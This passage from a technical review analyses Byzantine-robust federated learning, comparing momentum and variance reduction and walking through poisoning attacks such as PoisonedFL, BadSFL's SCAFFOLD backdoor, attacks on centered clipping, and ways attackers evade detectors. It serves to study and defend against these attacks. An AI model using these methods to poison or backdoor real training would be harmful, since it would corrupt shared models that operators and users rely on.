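Changing the length of memory gave the most direct evidence on temporal averaging. These runs used the very uneven data and five Byzantine clients.

| β | No attack | Adaptive attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
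| 0 | 75.5% | 73.4% | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 88.2% | 82.7% | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 88.0% | 74.0% | 14.0 |
| 0.97 | 78.3% | 51.0% | 27.3 |

Some momentum improved accuracy with or without the attack, but the damage from the attack grew steadily with β. At β = 0.97, the model did worse under attack than with no momentum. These estimates of the damage are approximate because the runs without an attack divided the data among 25 honest clients instead of 20. The damage may have grown because a long average weakens the gradient the clients share as it changes direction, while the lasting differences between clients, and the attack scaled to them, keep their size.

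## How far does reducing variance protect training?

With a fixed β, momentum always leaves some sampling noise, and a larger β gives older gradients more weight in the average. Other variance-reduction algorithms can remove nearly all of the noise. They rely on each client's dataset being finite, which lets the client recompute gradients on the same examples as the model changes. Several researchers have proposed these algorithms as defences, because when honest clients' vectors lie close together, a poisoned vector must be closer to them to avoid detection.

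### Three ways to remove sampling noise

In SAGA, each client keeps a table with the latest gradient it has computed for each of its examples. In each round it draws one example, j, and sends

g = ∇fⱼ(x) − sⱼ + s̄

Here ∇fⱼ(x) is the new gradient on that example, sⱼ is the stored one, and s̄ is the average of the whole table. The client then replaces sⱼ with the new gradient.

Suppose the tenth client in the earlier ten-client example has many examples with losses ½(x−bⱼ)², and the bⱼ average 10. The gradient on one example is x − bⱼ, which varies with the example drawn. If the client last saw example j when the model was at xⱼ, then sⱼ is xⱼ − bⱼ. Under SAGA the client sends x − xⱼ + x̄ − 10, where x̄ is the average of the xⱼ. The bⱼ term cancels. Once the model stops moving, xⱼ and x̄ are equal, and the client sends exactly x − 10. SAGA removes the noise but keeps the offset of −10, whether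 the data are genuine or poisoned.

The MARINA family of algorithms needs no table. In each round, with a small probability p, every client computes the full gradient over its own data. Otherwise, each client computes one batch's gradient at both the new model and the previous one, and adds the difference to the server's last combined gradient. If the model has moved only a little, the difference is small, and so is its noise. The occasional full gradients stop errors from accumulating.

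A third method adds a correction to momentum:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1−β) gₜ(xₜ) + β (gₜ(xₜ) − gₜ(xₜ₋₁))

Both gradients in the last term use the current batch. Their difference estimates how far the gradient has changed since the last step, and adding it brings the old average up to date. For the loss ½x² with noise εₜ that doesn't depend on x, the error follows

mₜ − xₜ = β(mₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₁) + (1−β)εₜ

This is an ordinary momentum average of the noise, with no error from outdated gradients.

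| Method | Sampling noise that remains | Extra cost to the client |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | None once the model settles | One stored gradient per example |
| MARINA | Shrinks with the length of the steps | Occasional full gradients |
| Corrected momentum | (1−β)/(1+β) of the variance | Two gradients per step |

A client with 2,000 images and a network of 11 million parameters would have to store 22 billion numbers in SAGA's table.

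### Byrd-SAGA and Byz-VR-MARINA

Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, combined SAGA with the geometric median and called the result Byrd-SAGA. For losses with curvature of at least μ, they bounded the squared distance from the minimum at which training settles. With an exact geometric median, the bounds are

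SGD: 4C²(σ² + ζ²)/μ²  Byrd-SAGA: 10C²ζ²/μ²

where C = (2−2δ)/(1−2δ). The sampling noise has dropped out of the second bound. If all honest clients hold the same data, that bound is zero, however noisy their individual gradients are. But its constant is larger, so it improves on the first bound only when σ² is more than 1.5 times ζ².

Wu and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with 50 honest and 20 Byzantine clients. The table gives its accuracy with the geometric median.

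| Attack | SGD, one example | SGD, batches of 50 | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Random noise around the honest average | 92.5% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| −3 times the honest average | 0.03% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| Vectors that cancel the honest sum | 26.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |

Under the last two attacks, training failed without noise reduction but produced a usable model with it. Larger batches performed about as well as SAGA, and better in three of the four rows, but they required 50 gradients per client per round, compared with one for SAGA.

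Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, object that Byrd-SAGA's guarantee is weak even without attackers. The number of rounds in it grows with the square of the number of examples per client, which is far worse than for ordinary SAGA. The proof for SAGA needs a combined gradient that is correct on average, and the geometric median is biased. They therefore started from a MARINA algorithm, whose proof tolerates bias better, and added a robust aggregator. For their method, Byz-VR-MARINA, the expected squared length of the true gradient after T rounds is at most a term of order 1/T plus

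24cδζ²/p

where c again measures the quality of the aggregator. With this method, halving the length of the gradient takes about four times as many rounds, as long as the gradient is well above the floor. Under the earlier bound for client momentum, it takes sixteen times as many once noise dominates.

The floor can be far above the lower bound of δζ²/4. A natural choice for p is the batch size divided by the number of examples, so that full gradients take no more computation on average than ordinary batches. With batches of 32 and 2,000 examples, p is 0.016 and the floor is 1,500cδζ².

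Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on a two-class problem with four honest clients and one Byzantine client, under flipped labels, reversed gradients and both noise-hiding attacks. The method's error fell exponentially, and none of the others matched that. Every client in this test had the entire dataset, so ζ was zero, the most favourable case for variance reduction.

### Bounds from 2026

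In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) have each client apply momentum twice, first averaging its gradients and then averaging the resulting momentum vectors with the same β. They prove that the second average roughly halves the remaining noise variance when β is close to 1. At β = 0.9, it lowers the variance from 5.3% to 2.6% of its original value, but doubles the average age of the gradients from 9 to 18 steps. A single average with β = 0.949 leaves the same amount of noise with gradients about as old, so on those two measures the second average does little that a larger β wouldn't do. In the paper's bounds, its main benefit is to reduce the errors from compressing clients' messages.

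A second version of the method adds the correction term. Both versions' bounds contain the term 32κζ², where κ is the ratio, defined earlier, of an aggregator's worst-case squared error to the honest variance. In the experiments, 8 of 20 clients were Byzantine, so κ was at least 2 for any aggregator, and the bound allows a gradient eight times as long as ζ. In practice, both versions trained quickly on a two-class problem with uneven data, while Byz-VR-MARINA's loss fluctuated considerably under attack.

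Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, relax a different assumption. Most proofs assume that the gradient changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. This fails even for x⁴, whose gradient changes faster the further x is from zero. Their assumption lets the rate of change grow with the length of the gradient. To keep training stable, the server divides the combined momentum by its own length, so every step has a length set in advance. Apart from terms for the starting point and the shape of the loss, the bound on the length of the true gradient is

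2σ/(√G · T^¼) + 4κσ/T^¼ + 4κζ

with G honest clients and T rounds. (They define κ with unsquared distances, so its values differ from those of Li and colleagues.) Suppose σ is 10 and ζ is 2. After 10,000 rounds, the middle term has fallen from 40κ to 4κ, and the last is still 8κ. Halving the middle term again would take 160,000 rounds.

All these results assume the noise has finite variance. Some federated training produces occasional gradients so extreme that this assumption fails. Tao, Zhang and colleagues report in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails* that such noise lowered the accuracy of three existing robust methods by 7 to 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10. In their own method, honest clients clip each gradient before adding it to their momentum. The bound on the spread of the honest momentum vectors has one noise term with the familiar factor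 (1−β)/(1+β) and others that depend on the clipping limit. It also has a heterogeneity term, 3ζ², that contains neither β nor the limit.

Tao and colleagues also analyse a version that clips the momentum instead. Their proof relies on a lemma that the expected size of a client's momentum shrinks toward zero as β approaches 1. A constant gradient is a counterexample, because the momentum eventually reaches the gradient's full size. The guarantee for this version is therefore in doubt.

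The same separation appears in Toso and colleagues' 2026 paper on representation learning. In their bound on the spread of honest momentum, (1−β)/(1+β) multiplies the sampling noise but not the differences between clients' expected gradients. They reduce those differences by changing the model so that each client keeps its own final layer and the server combines only the layers below it. If one set of shared layers can suit all honest clients, the differences between their gradients for those layers shrink toward zero as training proceeds.

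With 50 honest and 5 Byzantine clients, giving each client a private final layer raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 38 to 42 percentage points. Each client had images of only two classes and tested the model on similar data, so a private final layer had a much easier task than a shared one. Much of the gain would probably appear even without attackers.

### Diminishing returns

A simple formula shows how the two kinds of spread limit the benefit of averaging. Let v be the share of noise variance that remains, and take

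δ(vσ² + ζ²)

as the scale of the squared error that attackers can cause. This is an illustration, not a theorem. It leaves out the constants in the bounds and ignores the error from outdated gradients. The table uses δ = 0.2, σ² = 100 and ζ² = 4.

| Averaging | v | Error scale | Share due to heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20.8 | 4% |
| β = 0.9 | 0.053 | 1.85 | 43% |
| β = 0.99 | 0.0050 | 0.90 | 89% |
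| β = 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.81 | 99% |
| All noise removed | 0 | 0.80 | 100% |

In this example, going from no averaging to β = 0.9 cuts the error scale by 91%. Raising β to 0.99, which makes the memory about ten times as long, lowers the error scale by another 0.95, but the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.09. Heterogeneity contributes more to the error than noise does once β passes about 0.92. At β = 0.99, halving the heterogeneity ζ² would lower the error scale from 0.90 to 0.50, while removing all the noise would lower it only to 0.80.

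The result depends on the ratio of σ² to ζ². If honest clients draw from the same data, ζ is zero and the error falls in proportion to the noise. If their differences are as large as the noise, removing all the noise only halves the error.

### Poison in the stored state

Variance reduction relies on stored information that an attacker may be able to corrupt. In Byrd-SAGA, each client keeps its own table, so a Byzantine client can falsify only that one. Wu and colleagues also mention a design in which the server keeps the tables and clients upload individual gradients, and they note that attackers could then upload false entries.

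The danger is greater when honest clients use the stored information in their own calculations. This happens in SCAFFOLD, a federated algorithm for clients with different data. Each client keeps a control variate cᵢ, an estimate of its own usual gradient, and the server keeps their average, c. During local training, the client replaces its gradient gᵢ with

gᵢ − cᵢ + c

If cᵢ is close to ∇f + hᵢ and c is close to ∇f, SCAFFOLD's corrected gradient is close to ∇f plus sampling noise. The correction removes hᵢ, the client's lasting difference from ∇f, which momentum cannot do. However, c is correct only if the clients report their control variates honestly.

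In the ten-client example, nine clients have the gradient x and the tenth has x − 10. If the control variates are up to date, their average is x − 1. Each of the nine then computes x − x + (x − 1), and the tenth computes (x − 10) − (x − 10) + (x − 1). All ten send x − 1, so training settles at x = 1 whether the server uses the mean, the median or Krum. If the tenth client's data are poisoned, the right answer is 0, which is where training would have settled using the median of the original gradients. Robust aggregation offers no protection because the honest clients' updates already include the poisoned client's contribution. The server could also combine the control variates with a median, but that would suppress the tenth client even if its data were genuine.

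Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Cost of Scaffold!*, studied this weakness with BadSFL, a backdoor attack on SCAFFOLD. The attacker uses the server's control variate to predict how the model will change, and trains a backdoor that should survive later updates. It also generates synthetic images of classes missing from its own data, which helps preserve the model's accuracy on clean inputs. In the published algorithm, the attacker computes the control variate it reports from its poisoned model, much as an honest client would from its own model.

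The experiments used 20 clients, half of them in each round, and the attacker took part from round 10 to round 40. On CIFAR-10, BadSFL's backdoor still worked on more than 90% of the chosen images at round 100, 60 rounds after the attacker left. For the comparison attacks, the rate fell below 50% after round 60. BadSFL also remained effective against four defences, including pruning and differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model reveals about any one client's data. None of the four combined client momentum with a robust aggregator.

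Han and colleagues conclude that a poisoned control variate makes honest clients unknowingly help the attacker. The ten-client arithmetic supports that mechanism, but their experiments don't isolate it. They compared different attacks on SCAFFOLD, and BadSFL's advantage could also come from its synthetic images or its training objective. A direct test would run the same attack with and without control variates.

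Byz-VR-MARINA also has shared state, because in most rounds honest clients add their gradient differences to the server's previous combined gradient. If that gradient contains an error, all honest vectors contain it too, so a robust aggregator does not filter it out. The error can persist until the next round of full gradients, on average 62 rounds later when p = 0.016.

### The cost of long memory

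In the method of Tao and colleagues, every step has length η, and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The bound on the error from outdated gradients is

βηL/(1−β)

which is 9ηL at β = 0.9 and 99ηL at β = 0.99. Keeping the error the same at the larger β requires steps one eleventh as long, and training then takes more rounds to cover the same distance.

Suppose the noise variance is 100 and the honest gradient drifts steadily by 0.05 per step. With β = 0.9, the remaining noise variance is 5.3 and the squared error from the delay is 0.2. With β = 0.99, the variance falls to 0.5 but the squared error rises to 24.5, so the longer average is much less accurate. The sum of the two is lowest near β = 0.955. All honest clients share this delay, so it doesn't make an attacker harder to detect, but it biases the honest average. In the Muon experiments, accuracy fell at β = 0.97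 both with and without an attack, which is consistent with such a bias.

SAGA avoids the delay in one respect, because its message equals the client's current gradient on average, however old the stored gradients are. The stored gradients it subtracts and adds cancel on average. But old ones bring back some noise, because a client that draws one of 2,000 examples per round returns to each example only once in 2,000 rounds on average, and the model may have moved far in the meantime.

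Long memory also delays the benefit of correcting a client's data. If the hospital with wrong labels corrects them, momentum with β = 0.99 still carries 37% of the old error 100 steps later. A Byzantine client has no such delay, because it can choose a new vector in every round regardless of what it sent before.

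## What can attackers do by being consistent?

A Byzantine client often does more harm by sending nearly the same vector in every round than by varying it, because averaging over time doesn't weaken a constant bias. In one recent attack, fake clients send updates in the same direction for thousands of rounds. Another attack exploits the slowly changing reference point in centered clipping.

### How changing direction weakens an attack

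Özfatura and colleagues isolated the effect of consistency by altering Baruch and colleagues' attack, which shifts every parameter by a fraction of the honest clients' standard deviation. The shifts normally point in almost the same direction from one round to the next. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.94 without momentum and 0.995 with momentum at β = 0.9. The researchers then reversed the shift every other round without changing its size. The usual attack does serious damage when the server uses a trimmed mean, but training converged normally under the alternating version.

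In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that earlier attacks partly cancel themselves in the same way. They trained a digit classifier with a trimmed mean and measured what share of the coordinates in an attacker's update changed sign from one round to the next. Under MPAF, an attack that pulls the model toward a random target model, the share was always above 35%. One likely reason is that the pull reverses whenever a parameter overshoots its target. Under an attack that Fang and colleagues published in 2020, about 10% of the signs changed in each of the first 1,000 or so rounds, and the model made many errors. The share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

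A simple calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose an attacker pushes one parameter by 1 every round, and the push changes sign between rounds with a fixed probability. The table gives the typical distance the pushes add up to and how much of their amplitude remains after momentum.

| Chance of a sign change per round | Total push after 1,000 rounds | Kept by momentum, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
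| 100% | 0 | 5% |
| 50% | 32 | 23% |
| 40% | 39 | 28% |
| 10% | 95 | 57% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 100% |

At 40%, the attack accumulates hardly faster than random noise. A push that never changes sign goes about 26 times as far.

### PoisonedFL

In Xie, Fang and Gong's attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker picks a random sign for every model parameter before the attack begins. All the fake clients then send updates with those signs in every round, changing only the sizes. The attacker sees no honest client's data or updates and does not know which defence the server uses. But the server sends the global model to every client, so the attacker can check whether the model is moving in the chosen direction. If it is not, the attacker sends smaller updates.

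Attackers don't need to know anything about the task to choose which direction to push the model. When Xie and colleagues moved an accurate model far enough along a random direction, it did little better than guessing.

Sending identical fake updates helps them pass a filter based on distances between updates. In a model with many parameters, a fake update in a random direction is nearly at right angles to every honest one. Suppose the honest updates share a common part of length 0.5 and each has noise of length 1, while every fake client sends the same update of length 1. The squared distance is then about 2 between two honest updates, about 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25 between a fake and an honest one, and 0 between two fake ones. With 120 honest and 24 fake clients in a round, Krum scores each client by adding up the squared distances to its 118 nearest neighbours. An honest client scores about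 236 and a fake one about 214, so the fake updates look more typical.

When the server combines updates by taking the median, the 24 fake clients can shift the result by all sending high values for some parameter. The median then moves to about the 60th percentile of the honest values, a quarter of a standard deviation above the honest median. This shift is small, but it has the same sign in every round, so the model keeps moving until the honest gradients grow large enough to cancel it. Limiting the length of each update makes the attackers' push smaller but doesn't change its direction.

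The main experiments used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, so one client in six was fake. The server sampled 10% of all clients in each round. Xie and colleagues tested five datasets, covering handwritten characters, clothing, small photographs and shopping records, with plain averaging and eight defences:

- MultiKrum, the median, the trimmed mean and a limit on update length.
- FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to clients whose updates resemble the result.
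- FLAME, which groups clients by the direction of their models and drops suspicious groups.
- FLCert, which trains several models on separate groups of clients and lets them vote.
- FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time.

PoisonedFL raised the test error by between 15.84 and 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and rule, the final model was close to random guessing or worse. The largest increase was against plain averaging, and the largest against a defence was 87.93 points. The table gives the error on handwritten digits, where random guessing has an error of 90%.

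| Defence | No attack | Most harmful of seven earlier attacks | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 2.1% | 6.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Length limit | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 4.3% | 88.6% |
| FLCert | 3.3% | 6.5% | 88.1% |
| FLDetector | 4.7% | 99.7% | 90.0% |

In this comparison, Xie and colleagues gave five of the seven earlier attacks the advantage of access to every honest client's update. FLDetector classified all of PoisonedFL's fake clients as honest because it identifies attackers by their inconsistency.

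Measurements on the shopping data support the explanation that small pushes accumulate. MultiKrum let through only about 32% of the fake updates, but by the end of training the model had moved about ten times as far from its starting point as under any earlier attack, and every parameter had moved in the direction the attacker chose. FLAME let through more fake updates, 44%, but the model moved only about 2.5 times as far, and its error rose the least in the study.

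None of the eight defences uses client momentum, so the experiments don't show how well PoisonedFL would work against it. The Krum example suggests that this depends on how much honest clients differ. If they draw from the same data and send momentum with β = 0.9, an honest client's score falls from 236 to about 12, while a fake client's is still about 124. Even an update of length zero would score 29, because it lacks the part that honest updates share. To pass, the attacker would have to replace its purely random direction with a small shift added to the honest average. But if the honest clients also have lasting differences of length 1, an honest client still scores about 248 with momentum and a fake one about 219, so the attack passes again.

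### Detectors built for PoisonedFL

Because the signs of the fake clients' updates never change, a server that keeps a record of each client's updates should be able to spot them. Xie and colleagues built a detector that counts how many coordinates of each client's update change sign between consecutive rounds, averages the counts over recent rounds and sorts the clients into two groups. The server removes the group with fewer changes and trains a new model without it.

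The detector accurately identified fake clients that used the original attack. In a modified version, each fake client flipped the signs of a small random share of its coordinates every round and shrank those coordinates to almost zero. With enough flips, the detector caught none of the fake clients, and the attack still ruined models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

This evasion succeeds partly because the detector counts every coordinate equally, even those of negligible size. Cosine similarity gives more weight to large coordinates, and it would stay close to 1 between a fake client's successive updates. Xie and colleagues did not test a detector based on cosine similarity. An attacker could respond to one by adding noise, and it might also flag honest clients with unusual data, because each such client's updates tend to be similar from round to round.

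A detector based on the distances between clients worked when all the fake clients sent the same update. It failed when they randomly varied the sizes of their updates' coordinates while keeping the signs, even though the detector knew how many clients were fake, which a real server would not. As a third countermeasure, the server rescaled the model's total movement to a fixed length. This lowered the error, but it remained high because rescaling cannot correct the direction of the movement.

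### Attacking the reference point of centered clipping

PoisonedFL uses a direction chosen in advance, while the attack of Özfatura and colleagues bases its direction on v, the server's combined momentum from the previous round. Centered clipping pulls any client's vector that lies more than τ from v back toward v. Earlier attackers added their shifts to the current honest average, which is already some distance from v, so clipping shrank the shift along with the honest movement. This attack instead places the attackers' vectors around v. An attacker who knows the learning rate can calculate v from two successive global models.

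Centered clipping depends only on a vector's distance from v, so a shift of length τ passes unchanged in any direction. Özfatura and colleagues chose shifts perpendicular to the reference direction, which are harder to notice than shifts directly against it. With momentum, v changes slowly, so shifts computed from it by the same rule point in similar directions from one round to the next.

Clipping can favour the attackers. For example, suppose τ is 0.1 and 5 of 25 clients are Byzantine. Each honest vector differs from v by a shared correction of length 0.2, which training needs, and by noise of length 1. The table gives the honest and Byzantine clients' contributions to the next combined vector, leaving out the honest noise, which partly cancels.

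| Honest vectors | Common correction after clipping | Attackers' shift |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| β = 0.9, same data | 0.052 | 0.020 |
| β = 0.9, lasting differences of length 1 | 0.015 | 0.020 |

Without clipping, the common correction would be 0.16. Clipping removes most of it because each honest vector is mainly noise, while the attackers' vectors contain only v and the shift. Momentum restores part of the correction when honest clients have the same data, but not when their lasting differences are as large as the noise was before momentum reduced it.

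The attackers' vectors can even look more normal than honest ones. Özfatura and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between v and each group's momentum on CIFAR-10, with the data divided evenly among the clients.

| Clipping radius | Group | β = 0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | Honest | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| τ = 0.1 | Attackers | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| τ = 1 | Honest | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
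| τ = 1 | Attackers | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

A filter that removed the clients least similar to the previous result would remove honest clients first. The gap between attackers and honest clients is much wider at the smaller radius. Part of this gap comes from the setup, because the attackers start from v, which in these runs already contained their earlier shifts.

With 5 Byzantine clients out of 25, τ = 1 and β = 0.99, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.9%, compared with 84.6% under the attack of Baruch and colleagues and 85.8% under inner-product manipulation. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to 19.2%, compared with 59.0% and 61.0% under the same two attacks. The attackers in these tests knew everything the honest clients computed. A version that built its shift from v alone, which is effectively public, also worked.

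Momentum still reduced the damage in many cases. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under the new attack when three of the 25 clients are Byzantine.

| Aggregator | Even data, β = 0 / 0.9 / 0.99 | Uneven data, β = 0 / 0.9 / 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 32% / 63% / 76% | 28% / 29% / 17% |
| Centered clipping, τ = 1 | 34% / 72% / 66% | 30% / 44% / 37% |
| Geometric median | 61% / 66% / 71% | 22% / 43% / 44% |
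| Trimmed mean | 61% / 66% / 76% | 32% / 51% / 49% |

On evenly divided data, every rule did better with momentum than without it. On uneven data, the gains were mostly smaller or ended at β = 0.9, as expected when lasting differences dominate. Centered clipping with τ = 0.1 and momentum failed to converge on the uneven data even without attackers. A predictable reference point weakens the defence, but in these tests removing momentum would usually have given worse results.

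Özfatura and colleagues also proposed a remedy, sequential centered clipping. The server sorts clients by how similar their vectors are to v and divides the sorted list into clusters. It then forms small groups by drawing one client at random from each cluster. It averages the first group, clips the average around v and uses the result as the reference for the next group. The attackers can't know the later reference points in advance. Since their vectors all resemble v, they also tend to fall into the same cluster, so the draw spreads them over different groups, where averaging with honest clients dilutes each attacker's vector.

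With β = 0.9, the new rule's accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to that of training without attackers. Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is weaker when attackers fall into several clusters, as they can under Baruch and colleagues' attack. They did not test an attacker who knows about the new rule. Such an attacker would still know the first reference point exactly, and each group can move that point by at most τ.

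### A retest of PoisonedFL

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) retested PoisonedFL in *XFED*, where they compared it with a new attack of their own. For some defences, they measured much smaller losses of accuracy than the original study did. Both studies used the shopping data, and the table gives the losses in percentage points. In the larger of the two retests, the server sampled 1% of the clients in each round.

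| Rule | Original, 1,440 clients | Retest, 10,000 clients | Retest, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.7 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Median | 53.8 | 43.2 | 35.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.5 | 62.2 | 43.0 |
| MultiKrum | 62.5 | 41.4 | 4.7 |
| FLTrust | 45.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| FLAME | 15.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The retest confirms that PoisonedFL can seriously damage the median and the trimmed mean on these data, but it does not reproduce the failure of FLTrust. The results differ even more on handwritten digits, where FLAME lost 3.6 points and FLTrust lost 7.2 in the retest, compared with about 85 each in the original.

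Mouri and colleagues attribute the difference to PoisonedFL's sensitivity to its settings and say the attack transfers poorly to federations with few clients. The MultiKrum row fits this explanation, but FLTrust and FLAME withstood the attack even with 10,000 clients. Training length may matter more, because the attack works by accumulation and the original experiments ran for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds, while the retests ran for 250 to 1,000. On the shopping data, both studies used the same learning rate, so the attack could accumulate far less in the shorter run.

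That can't fully explain the results on the digits, where Mouri and colleagues used a learning rate a hundred times as high as the original's. Their 275 rounds allowed more total movement than the original's 6,000, even though clients in the original took about two steps per round. The two sets of experiments also used different models and divided the data differently. Running both with the same model, learning rate and number of rounds would show which of these differences matters.

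### Attackers who do not communicate

PoisonedFL's fake clients share a set of signs. In Mouri and colleagues' XFED attack, compromised devices do not communicate with each other. Each one computes an honest result from its own data, then pushes it in the opposite direction. It uses past changes in the global model to judge how large a push will escape notice.

Such attackers can still act alike because they all receive the same global model. The paper defines what a client sends as its whole local model, and reversing that would push the weights toward zero. All local models start the round from the same point, so the attackers' pushes would then be nearly identical and change little between rounds. Elsewhere the paper says the attackers reverse the client's update, which would make the pushes vary more. Mouri and colleagues do not measure how consistent the pushes are, so their results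 are weaker evidence about persistence than those of Xie and colleagues.

With 20% of clients compromised, the stronger version of XFED lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by 12 to 15 points against the median, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum, and by 79 points against FLAME. Mouri and colleagues suggest that defences based on removing outliers fail because the attack's updates don't look like outliers, while parameter-by-parameter rules still trim some of the attack. MultiKrum doesn't fit this explanation, since it also accepts or rejects whole updates. FLTrust did best, with losses between 1.8 and 8.8 points in all nine settings. Unlike the other defences, it has a clean dataset to compare clients with.

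### How many clients can an attacker control?

Most of these experiments give the attacker about a fifth of the clients. Mouri and colleagues point out that this means 200,000 devices in a system with a million phones. Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker need not break into real phones, because software can imitate them cheaply and an open system lets anyone take part. Mouri and colleagues reply that a system that verifies its clients may reject the imitations, and they consider malware on real phones more plausible. XFED removes the need to coordinate the infected phones, but the malware still has to reach them. Neither group measured how many fake or infected clients a deployed system would admit.

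Fewer fake clients can be enough in some settings. On CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5% of the honest ones broke every defence that Xie and colleagues tested except MultiKrum and FLAME. With a million honest phones, that would still mean 50,000 fake ones taking part over thousands of rounds. The operator would also have time to react, because an attack that ruins accuracy shows up as soon as someone tests the model on clean examples.

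Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that production systems are much harder to poison than laboratory experiments suggest. According to Mouri and colleagues, the paper argues that coordinated attacks are impractical because of the cost and the risk of detection, and concludes that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. Mouri and colleagues disagree, citing the damage in their own experiments. But those experiments start with 20% of clients compromised, so they don't rebut the argument that attackers can't compromise that many in production.

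Plain averaging needs at least a limit on the length of updates. With a limit of τ, attackers who make up a share δ of the clients can move the mean by at most δτ per round, which is 0.17τ for one client in six and 0.001τ for one in a thousand. Consistent attackers can make even the smaller push accumulate over many rounds, but the model stops moving once the honest clients' average update opposes the push with a length of 0.001τ. When only one client in a thousand is an attacker, the argument that real systems are fairly safe from untargeted attacks is plausible, except where the honest loss is so flat that the model moves far before the honest updates are large enough to cancel the push.

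Xie and colleagues concede that PoisonedFL is harder to use in federations of hospitals or banks, because the members are few and usually verified. But a single compromised member is then a large share of the total, a quarter in the four-hospital example. In the experiments of Özfatura and colleagues on evenly divided photographs, one Byzantine client out of 25 reduced the accuracy of centered clipping without momentum to between 57% and 60%, while other attacks left it near 86%. With momentum at β = 0.9, the same client reduced accuracy by only about two points.

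## What if a client follows the rules but its data are poisoned?

A client can also do harm by poisoning only its data. It still follows the training procedure correctly, so its update is a true gradient, but of the wrong loss. Like an honest client's gradient, it persists, changes smoothly as the model changes, and carries ordinary sampling noise. This makes data poisoning the hardest case for a defence based on averaging over time.

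### Flipped labels in logistic regression

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, shows the problem exactly. Each example has a list of features u and a label y, which is 0 or 1. If the model gives label 1 the probability q, the gradient on that example is

(q − y)u

When all the weights are zero, q is ½ for every example, so the gradient is −½u if the label is 1 and ½u if it is 0. Flipping the label reverses the gradient without changing its length, so a limit on length would not catch it. Let g be the client's expected gradient with the right labels. If the client flips a random fraction p of them, its expected gradient becomes

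(1−p)g + p(−g) = (1−2p)g

A client with a fraction p of its labels flipped sends (1−2p)g, which is 0.8g when 10% are flipped, zero when half are flipped, and −g when all are flipped. Momentum leaves the factor 1−2p unchanged for every β. The server can't correct for this factor because it doesn't have g. A client with 30% of its labels flipped sends 0.4g, but an honest client whose features predict its labels less well could send the same gradient.

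As training moves away from zero weights, q changes, but flipping still adds the same vector to the client's gradient: the average of p(2y−1)u over the client's examples. This vector doesn't depend on the model, so it stays constant while the honest gradient shrinks as the model improves.

The damage can still be small. Suppose ten clients have the same kind of data, with one feature that always equals 1, and label 1 is right for 90% of the examples. If all ten clients are honest, the model's predicted probability of label 1, q, settles at 0.9. If one client flips all its labels, the plain mean effectively trains on data in which 82% of the labels are 1, so q settles at 0.82. The model is less confident but still predicts label 1. With a median over the clients, q would settle at 0.9 because the nine honest clients agree.

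### Can poisoned data do as much harm as crafted gradients?

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions poisoned data can steer a model to the same target as malicious gradients. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each client has its own model and a penalty pulls it toward a shared global one. If an attacker can steer the global model to a target by sending gradients that converge to a fixed vector, it can also get the model as close as it likes to that target using only a poisoned dataset, and the reverse also holds.

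The proof first finds a model that would produce the attacker's gradients, then finds data that would train a client to that model. Suppose the global model is a single number x, and a client whose own model is θ sends the gradient x − θ. Nine honest clients have θ = 0, and the attacker wants x = 1. At x = 1 the honest gradients add up to 9, so the attacker's gradient has to settle at −9 for the total to be zero. A client with θ = 10 would send that gradient, since 1 − 10 = −9. The attacker therefore labels examples using a model with the value 10 and includes enough of them for training to recover that value. This is the tenth client from the earlier example, whose data pulled the model toward 10.

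The proof covers only attacks that converge. It excludes attacks that keep changing direction, but momentum weakens those anyway. An attacker can use poisoned data to reproduce the steady attacks that momentum lets through.

The theorem also requires convex losses, a constant learning rate, and a system in which any client with enough data recovers its own preferred model whatever the others send. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet the last condition. Deep networks generally don't, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The argument can still apply to a network's last layer if the other layers are fixed.

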